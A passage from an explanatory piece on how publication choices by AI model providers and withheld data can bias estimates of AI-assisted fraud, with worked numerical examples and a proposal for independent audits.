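| Model providers | Conversations, fraud scores, bans | To show that bans work | Liability, publicity, users' privacy |
| Police and complaint centres | Victims' reports | To find offenders | Privacy law, open investigations |
| Banks | Payments and refunds | To prevent further losses | Confidentiality, pressure to refund more |
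| Messaging platforms | Contacts between scammers and victims | To remove scam networks | Users' privacy, publicity |

OpenAI and Meta have already exchanged information about scammers, which contributed to further investigations. But a company can share leads about particular offenders without revealing how many it failed to catch. Goldstein and Sastry noted in 2024 that no third party verified whether AI companies would detect particular kinds of misuse.

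Providers also choose which cases to publish, and their choices could bias an estimate in either direction. Suppose a model made a real difference in 10% of the frauds a provider detected. If the provider finds those cases embarrassing and is half as likely to publish them as the others, they will make up about 5% of published cases. If it finds them more interesting and is four times as likely to publish them, they will make up about 31%. A reader who sees only the published cases can't tell which has happened.

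The same problem could affect the linked study. If the provider withheld half of the 120 banned accounts that matched later complaints, the complaint rate above the threshold would fall from 6% to 3.1%, and the apparent benefit of the ban would rise from 2 to 4.9 percentage points. An outside auditor should therefore take the full list of accounts and scores before the matching begins. For case reports, the auditor could publish a random sample of banned accounts with identifying details removed. That would correct for the provider's choice of cases, but not for the offenders the provider never detected.
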